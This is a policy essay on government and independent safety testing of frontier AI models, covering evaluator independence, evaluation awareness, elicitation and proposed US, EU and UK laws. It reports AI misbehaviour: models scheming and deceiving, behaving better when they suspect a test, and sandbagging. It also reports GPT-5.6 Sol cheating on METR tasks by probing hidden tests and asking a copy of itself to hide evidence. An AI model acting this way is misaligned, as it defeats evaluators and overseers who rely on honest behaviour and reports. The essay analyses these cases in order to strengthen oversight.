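Anthropic withdrew one of the industry's strongest promises on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's safety policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

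Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the speed of AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the model's risks are contained, in which case it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic itself would judge whether either condition holds, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure. Neither condition would apply in a close race between developers with uneven safeguards.

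The old pledge concerned safeguards and gave government testers no access, so dropping it did not remove any tests. But a government can now be less confident that Anthropic will stop after a bad result, because Anthropic has kept that decision for itself, though it may well still stop.

The change was partly due to a validity problem. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, read an early draft and concluded that "methods to assess and mitigate risk are not keeping up" with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep or enforce if nobody can tell when a model has reached it.

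### Tests that led to changes

Voluntary testing has also worked. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for a user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the model could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. UK AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its software and retrained some classifiers.

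Apollo Research gave Anthropic a more serious warning in the same year. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further before it went on sale. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour, so the two sets of findings supported each other, though Apollo may not deserve all the credit.

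Developers have also delayed at least one release. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, although it is not public whether any test result prompted the request.

In the cases where the findings are known, the developer could fix the problem and still launch its product. These cases are good evidence that developers listen to outside testers when they can still launch, but much weaker evidence of what a developer would do if the only remedy were to give up a launch on which it had staked a year's revenue.

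### What a willing developer still controls

A developer that agrees to a test usually chooses who will do it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) reported in October that experts saw this as a threat to evaluators' independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The developer may also use the work for its own purposes. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, will publish its findings, but it will also help debug training runs and has OpenAI's researchers as its "primary audience", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This work is useful and there is nothing improper about it, but a developer with several possible testers can pick the one whose methods are least likely to cause it trouble, and an outsider would struggle to notice.

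The developer also sets the timetable. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the paper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true, but automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

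Publication has been the most contested point. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. The same terms covered METR's earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR (2026) had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

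By September Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised their embedded evaluators editorial independence. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, the companies were still seeking strict control over what these evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports. A source familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

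A week later Anthropic described three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the two higher tiers can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they may criticise in public. METR is in the top tier, while SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest. Anthropic says it will consider moving SecureBio up after the current review. Starting a new partner with limited access is reasonable, but it means SecureBio is writing about a company that will soon decide whether to give it more access.

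Secrecy is a difficulty because the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. For example, how a developer trained a model may explain why the model deceives people, but rivals would also like to know it. Accounts differ on how much OpenAI edited the report on the Hugging Face attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters' reporting, says that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, while the researchers said their main conclusions had survived. More than 200 researchers have since signed a letter calling for independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection from retaliation by the companies.

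An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody edits its report. METR acknowledged having this incentive in its Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic recognises the problem in its rules for people who review its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they should have some source of income and standing besides their work with AI developers. Probably few experienced evaluators of frontier models comfortably meet that last condition. The rules also require a full outside review only when both a report covers a model capable of greatly speeding up research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version.

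A bad finding can also become evidence in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, as ITPro reported. A developer that expects lawsuits may prefer not to have such findings in writing. But the developer would look much worse in court if it had known about a risk and declined to test for it.

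### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how much these incentives matter for AI evaluators, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The factory chose the auditor, paid the fee and received the report, which also went to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for them.

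For those factories, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough for a proper audit. Factories in the other group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than an honest audit cost. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

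Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of the audits checked reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading within the limit. Some firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from the reform attracting more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a moderate improvement, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

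The researchers made all these changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

These audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a factory that didn't submit one, but the reports were still unreliable as long as the factory hired the auditor. This result applies quite directly to AI developers, since a law that ordered them to commission tests from a company of their choice might produce unreliable reports too. The reform also didn't get more factories to submit audits. About 30 per cent of the reformed factories submitted none in either year, a similar share to the other group, partly because some disputed that the rule applied to them.

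Other parts of the trial transfer less well. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, enough to assign at random, whereas METR alone appears in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes. The auditors' conflict of interest was about fees, while AI evaluators mostly worry about losing access. Some of the auditors evidently invented results, but there is no evidence that AI evaluators do. False readings could be caught in Gujarat because two honest engineers who sample the same chimney should get roughly the same number, whereas two honest teams testing the same model may get different results.

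Repeating a random share of the tests still looks worth copying. CAISI could rerun a fifth of a developer's tests on the same version of the model, without saying in advance which ones. That would expose invented results and careless work, even if it couldn't always show which team had measured the model's ability correctly.

Even an honest auditor in Gujarat could get a lower pollution reading than usual, because factories knew the date of the visit and could run their filters properly or burn less fuel that day. An AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested even if nobody has told it.

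### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test because the company in the scenario has a made-up name, the files are suspiciously tidy, or the temptation to misbehave is too convenient. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which were tests. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have ranked the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

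Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote in about 13 per cent of one set of transcripts that it thought it was being tested. Researchers then weakened the internal signals associated with that suspicion, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on the belief that it was being tested. The size of this effect is hard to determine because weakening those signals may have changed other things as well.

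Awareness can distort tests of capability too. In experiments that Apollo published in 2024, some models deliberately got sums wrong after reading in a document that a high score in arithmetic would lead their developers to remove the skill. Researchers call this sandbagging. The experiment was artificial, since the document practically gave the models a reason to do it. A model given thirty hacking tasks with its safeguards off might work out a reason for itself, but there is little public evidence that sandbagging has spoiled a real government test.

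Tests that convince a model nothing is real may also make it behave worse than it would in normal use. Some of the models in the summer's break-ins had written that they believed they were in a simulation, and carried on attacking real companies.

Testers have a few defences against a model that may behave differently when it suspects a test. They can read the model's written reasoning, if the developer provides it and hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. They can also build tests from records of real use, or examine the model's internals as Anthropic did. All of these methods need the developer's help, and Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness among the reasons why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. None of the methods proves that the model would act the same way when it is sure nobody is testing it.

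### Weak elicitation

A much more common problem than evaluation awareness is that testers fail to get the model's best performance. Developers can help prevent this. For the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its Codex software, a version of the model without safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. Many outside testers have had less cooperation.

Fine-tuning gives testers a stronger check than prompting alone. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models looked incompetent, and a tester who could only send prompts might have declared them harmless. But a small amount of further training on good examples often brought the whole ability back. The researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, however, and a model that had learned to hide something on its own might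 be harder to catch.

### Eleven hours or 270?

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a test that produced no usable number even though the developer supported it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It gives the model more than a hundred programming tasks that take a skilled person from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR uses the results to estimate the time horizon.

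METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid attack code in its intermediate answers to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

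The result depends on what one does with those attempts.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

At 11 hours, the model would be roughly as capable as one that Anthropic had released months earlier, while at 270 hours it could do jobs that take a person nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative to METR, which is why the upper end of that estimate's range is more than five years of full-time work.

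Each way of scoring can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, so METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring honest work. But the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried, and then 11 hours would be too low. A government worried about hacking would also care about the cheating itself, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the same skills as breaking into other people's computers.

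METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the long-run trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. So an independent evaluator relied partly on the developer's figures when it couldn't interpret a result. The conclusion may still be right. METR was open about its reasoning, and OpenAI had also told it about embarrassing incidents inside the company.

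METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the misbehaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents, and had avoided training the model in a way that would teach it to hide its thoughts, so METR thought the company would probably also notice something worse. This reasoning is plausible for a model that misbehaves openly but weaker for one that conceals what it does, and in some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model asked another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR itself says it would become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

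### What a legal duty could fix

The table sorts these failures by what a law could do about them.

| Failure | Type | What a legal duty could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test skipped or late | Supply | Set a deadline and a penalty | A rushed test may still be a poor one |
| Developer picks the tester or the model version | Supply | Let officials choose both | There are few qualified testers to choose from |
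| Too little time | Supply | Set a minimum period before release | An incident already under way will not wait |
| Findings held back | Supply | Let testers report to officials without approval | Some details would have to stay secret from the public |
| Tester fears losing access | Supply | Guarantee access next time | Testers may still want the developer's goodwill |
| Weak elicitation | Validity | Require fine-tuning access, tools and answers from engineers | Nobody can prove that the testers found the model's best performance |
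| Evaluation awareness | Validity | Open the model's reasoning, internals and records of real use | The model may still act differently when it thinks nobody is testing it |
| Cheating on tasks | Validity | Require complete transcripts | Testers must still decide how to score it |

A legal duty would help most with failures of supply, if somebody enforced it and the developer did not choose its own examiner. It could also improve validity indirectly, since testers with more time and deeper access make fewer mistakes. Under a court order, METR could have published its results on GPT-5.6 Sol without OpenAI's approval and demanded the raw data behind the scores that OpenAI shared. But it would still have had three estimates, the largest more than twenty times the smallest. Narrowing that range would have required longer tasks that are harder to cheat on, and somebody has to write those before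 the emergency.

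## Which laws compel safety testing, and which have been proposed?

Of the United States, Britain and the European Union, only the EU has a law that both requires developers to test their most powerful models and lets officials test those models themselves. California, New York and Illinois rely on published information and incident reports, and Illinois also relies on outside audits. Members of Congress have proposed much stronger powers, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026.

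### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such a risk. Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

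These duties leave the testing to the developer. The next three powers belong to the European Commission, which exercises them mainly through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check whether they are complying. The Commission sets the deadline, so in an emergency it could ask for an answer within days.

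Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so only if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must consult a board of member states first. The Commission can then demand access through the model's programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is probably broad enough to cover fine-tuning and access to a version with its safeguards off, but it mentions neither, and a developer could dispute a demand for either.

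Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer ignores such a request, or refuses access or documents, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine, so a developer might not pay for a long time.

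The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It is unclear how much the Commission has used them. The Act encourages a "structured dialogue" before any formal demand, and much of this can happen in private. A fine within the first four months would have been surprisingly quick.

The Act's greatest weakness in an emergency is that it may not give officials access to an unreleased model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue in court that officials have no right of access until release. The Commission could reply that a duty to find and reduce risks makes little sense if it begins only at release, and its 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

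### Three American states

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

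Developers choose their own tests under this law, but breaking a published promise to run a particular test can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation. This gives some voluntary commitments legal force, though a developer can change its framework if it explains why.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

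Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An audit could show that a developer had skipped tests it had promised to run. In an emergency, though, the last audit might be eleven months old and cover an earlier model.

The California and New York laws don't let officials test a model or delay its release, and Illinois relies on private auditors. These laws would give a government useful records, but no new testing capacity of its own.

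### Britain's emergency powers

If a developer refused to give UK AISI access to a model, the institute would have to turn to ministers. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can, including requisitioning property, banning activities and making disobedience a crime. In principle, ministers could order a developer to let UK AISI test its model or to postpone a release.

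The conditions are strict. An emergency must have happened, be happening or be "about to occur". It must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. Disruption of energy supplies can count as a threat to human welfare, so an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would probably qualify. It would be harder to show that a worrying test result qualifies, because ministers would have to argue that a disaster was about to happen even though nobody outside the company had the model. They would also need an urgent reason not to rely on existing law, and the regulations would have to be proportionate.

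Emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. The government did not use Part 2 even during covid. Instead, Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days. A short emergency bill might be the more likely route for AI too.

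Britain would also have trouble enforcing an order abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so ministers could reach its offices and many of its staff. An American developer that kept its weights on American servers would risk its British business by refusing, but British officials could not enter the data centre to enforce the order.

### The American bills

Several proposals before Congress differ on who should do the testing and who should have the power to stop a release. The table compares the main ones.

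| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Deadline | Power to block release | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model, or of a substantially modified one | NSA | 30 days, extendable by 30 | Yes, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations; ends if the government misses its deadline | No special procedure reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Regular assessments, or Commerce asks for one; an imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders | Private verifier, licensed by Commerce and hired by the developer | Reports at least every six months; no fixed deadline for extra assessments | Commerce can suspend for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 | District court in Washington, after a final order; constitutional claims at any time |
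| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | None | None for testing | Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Senate draft | A model that officials judge unsafe | Disputed | Not reported | Yes, but its extent is undecided | Challenge in federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Regular reviews; a near-term risk of mass harm for a halt | The developer and registered outside evaluators | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge decides before any halt |

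The American AI Security Act would make a government test a routine condition of release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially changed version, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that the agency would have "full access", but it is unclear whether that includes fine-tuning or a version without safeguards.

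If the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from officials who block a product by doing nothing, and it gives the NSA a reason to hire enough testers. But a dangerous model could also be released because three developers had submitted models in the same month. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is plausible for weapons, but the NSA would have to build up capacity too. No reviews could begin until the Commerce Department had written regulations.

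An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would similarly make developers take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, before deploying an advanced model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists fines of at least $1 million a day and records that the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025.

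The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, July 2026 text) would rely on private testers instead. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. A Commerce Department official could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.

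This has some of the weakness of the old pollution audits in Gujarat, because the developer would still choose and pay the verifier. The bill tries to limit the problem by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned of the fault and the developer had ignored the advice. The verifier's main job would be to judge whether the developer's whole system for managing risk was adequate, which is broader than testing a model. A verifier might spend months on governance and monitoring without running many hacking tasks of its own.

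Verifiers would not be available soon, whereas the emergency powers have no such delay. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued before they had to hire a verifier.

The July text would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. The clause has no start date of its own, and some federal duties would take up to a year to begin, so developers might temporarily have fewer legal duties than they have now.

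### Stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a cyber weapon or escaping its developer's control.

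The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. It would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, though the secretary could choose the hearing officer.

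No court could suspend a provisional order on ordinary grounds. A developer could bring a constitutional claim at once, but would have to wait for a final order before bringing any other claim. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. Fines for disobedience could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

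The bill would also make these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the bill could make that difficult to repeat. This limit on the government should appeal to developers who dislike the rest of the bill.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, with registered outside evaluators regularly reviewing the work. The draft's harm threshold is close to the FRONTIER Act's. But Commerce could not halt a model without first persuading a federal judge in Washington, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

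Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after its year of disputes with the government, but it is still a good idea because a judge can stop officials from using a safety power to punish a company they dislike. The drawback is that Commerce must have evidence before it can act, when the purpose of a delay may be to gather that evidence.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been discussing a third version. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, while Cruz later spoke of "independent judges" of AI safety, according to Roll Call's *Sen.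 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The senators had not published any text when the September report appeared.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, proposed splitting safety testing between government experts and outside groups. An aide suggested that the government experts might test for biological or nuclear weapons risks, while the outside groups test whether models deceive their operators or escape test environments. This division is sensible because it matches each group's expertise. Her framework has no legislative text, and she has not decided how to enforce it.

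The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so it is not a testing law. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) described the power more broadly, as covering systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day.

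The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face attack didn't count because it began in a cyber test. Officials could have replied that a test stops being structured once the agents have broken into another company. The text dates from 13 July, before anyone had publicly linked the attack to OpenAI, so its drafters may not have considered this problem. The bill would still help investigators considerably by requiring a developer under an order to preserve the model's weights and the developer's records of what the model had done.

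### Where the bills stand

None of the House bills is known to have left committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and referred it to two committees the same day. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Lieu planned to keep pushing for his bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The American AI Security Act was with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Anthropic's proposal remained a private draft.

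Bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. The FRONTIER Act may change before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was revising it to override only the weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

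Democrats will control both chambers in January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to end debate, and President Trump could veto what they pass. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas a final law would include.

### Ten days before release

Suppose an American developer, large enough to fall under every regime, plans to release a model worldwide in ten days. An early user tells officials that the model may be able to break into the computers that run power grids. The developer says its own tests were reassuring and refuses to delay.

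The European Commission could demand those test results on the first day and set a short deadline. If the results showed a serious gap, it could consult the member states and ask for access to the model, but the developer might answer that the Act does not cover an unreleased model. After ten days, the Commission would probably have documents and a dispute with the developer over access. The threat of a large fine might persuade the developer to leave Europe out of the launch, which would do little to protect European power grids if attackers could use the model from elsewhere.

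California would receive a public report on release day. New York's law, if in force by then, would produce a similar report. The Illinois audit might not be due for months. The incident-reporting deadlines would not help unless something had already gone wrong, because a suspected ability is not an incident.

British ministers could make emergency regulations within a day if they believed an attack was about to happen, but a single user's report would be a weak justification. UK AISI would do better to ask the developer for access and use the ten days for its lightest tests, which might just fit in that time.

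US officials could ask to use the voluntary framework from the June executive order, but that would need the cooperation of a developer that has just refused to wait. They could also try a demand under the Defense Production Act, which could lead to a dispute over whether the Act covers an unreleased model.

The AI Kill Switch Act would add no powers at this stage, because no incident has occurred. The Senate draft might let officials block the release, but its terms are too vague to tell how quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have ten days to convince a judge. The department's best evidence would be testimony from a registered evaluator who had already tested the model, since the user's report alone might not show a near-term risk of mass harm.

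The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce more time. If the secretary gave the developer two days' notice and then issued a provisional order, the release could be on hold for up to 45 days. A developer that requested a hearing immediately would get a decision within 30 days, and the order would end a week later unless the secretary made it final. That is enough time for fairly deep testing, but the bill gives Commerce no right to run the model itself. Commerce would have to order an extra assessment from the developer's verifier. If the developer had no verifier yet, the release would stop, but nobody would have to test the model. The secretary might get around this by making a satisfactory outside test a condition for lifting the order. The bill's definition of deployment excludes access for evaluation, so testers could still be given access while deployment was banned.

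Under the American AI Security Act, officials would not have needed the tip. If the developer had planned for a 30-day review, the NSA would already have had the model for about 20 days. It could focus the remaining ten days of testing on the grid systems that the user had mentioned, or extend the review, delaying the launch by up to a month. If the developer had not submitted the model, it could not lawfully release it on the planned date.

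## Would compulsion produce better tests than agreement?

Ball and Frazier argued in May that the government could get the tests it needs by asking. Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose bill would have the NSA test models before release, said on 17 November that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight, according to MeriTalk. Both sides have good arguments, though several are weaker than they first appear.

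### The case for compulsion

The most obvious advantage of a legal duty is that it applies to developers that would rather not take part. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has more reason to refuse testing than one that expects a clean result, because the findings could prevent a launch. A voluntary system might therefore test many safe models and miss a dangerous one.

No such refusal is publicly known in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that every major American frontier developer took part in CAISI's tests. But the terms are secret, so a developer could withhold some of what testers need without the public noticing. A legal duty would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no business in the country. It would also help more when developers withhold what testers need than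 when the tests themselves are invalid.

Compulsion can also treat competitors alike. A developer may fear that delaying a launch by itself will lose it customers to a rival. A rule for the whole industry removes much of that fear, as the ban on new cars did in 1942. This is a better argument for a general law than for an emergency order, which would probably name one company. That company's rivals could launch their models while testers examined its own.

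A law also continues to bind a company when its management changes. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that safety should not depend on who runs a company, and points out that drug companies have to run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge supports her argument, since a statute would have stayed in force whatever the company decided.

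But compulsory testing depends on who runs the government. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting order on his first day in office. In April 2026 the administration pushed out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. Congress could prevent the next president from repealing a testing duty, but a president could still neglect it. Hatheway thinks a federal review by intelligence agencies, under the influence of large technology companies, would be no better than leaving the decision to executives.

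### The case for agreement

Work under an agreement can start without a lawsuit. METR was investigating the Hugging Face attack nine days after OpenAI traced it, while the dispute that began with the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic was still in court after nine months. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want an investigation. Agreements can be slow if nobody prepared them beforehand, as FEMA's was in the pandemic. A compulsory power could work within days if Congress had already settled the procedure, so preparation probably matters more to speed than consent does.

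Ball and Frazier also think developers have their own reasons to agree. They imagine a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Politicians could then claim that someone had used it to tamper with the vote, and the claim would be hard to dismiss. A government test beforehand would give the developer some protection. This incentive exists without any legal threat, but it works only on developers that expect the public to find out and care.

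The best argument for agreement is that willing engineers can tell officials which questions they missed, while a subpoena gets answers only to the questions officials think to ask. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI removed obstacles that METR encountered, such as classifiers that interfered with its work. Officials drafting an order on the first day would probably not have foreseen these obstacles.

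Even when a company agrees to testing, outside assessors may not be free to talk to its staff. OpenAI's assessors need its permission before they talk to most employees, some of whom might be glad to help. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a government agency regularly interview employees at frontier developers and run a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. In one of their scenarios, worried employees don't know whom to contact or whether officials would take them seriously. A law that protected these employees could reveal information that would stay inside the company under a voluntary agreement.

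Supporters of agreement also worry that a company under orders has little reason to do more than the order requires. This is a real risk with elicitation, which is hard to check. But a developer can also do the minimum under an agreement, where it helps decide what the minimum is. For example, Anthropic voluntarily had outside evaluators test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had about a week.

### Powers turned to other ends

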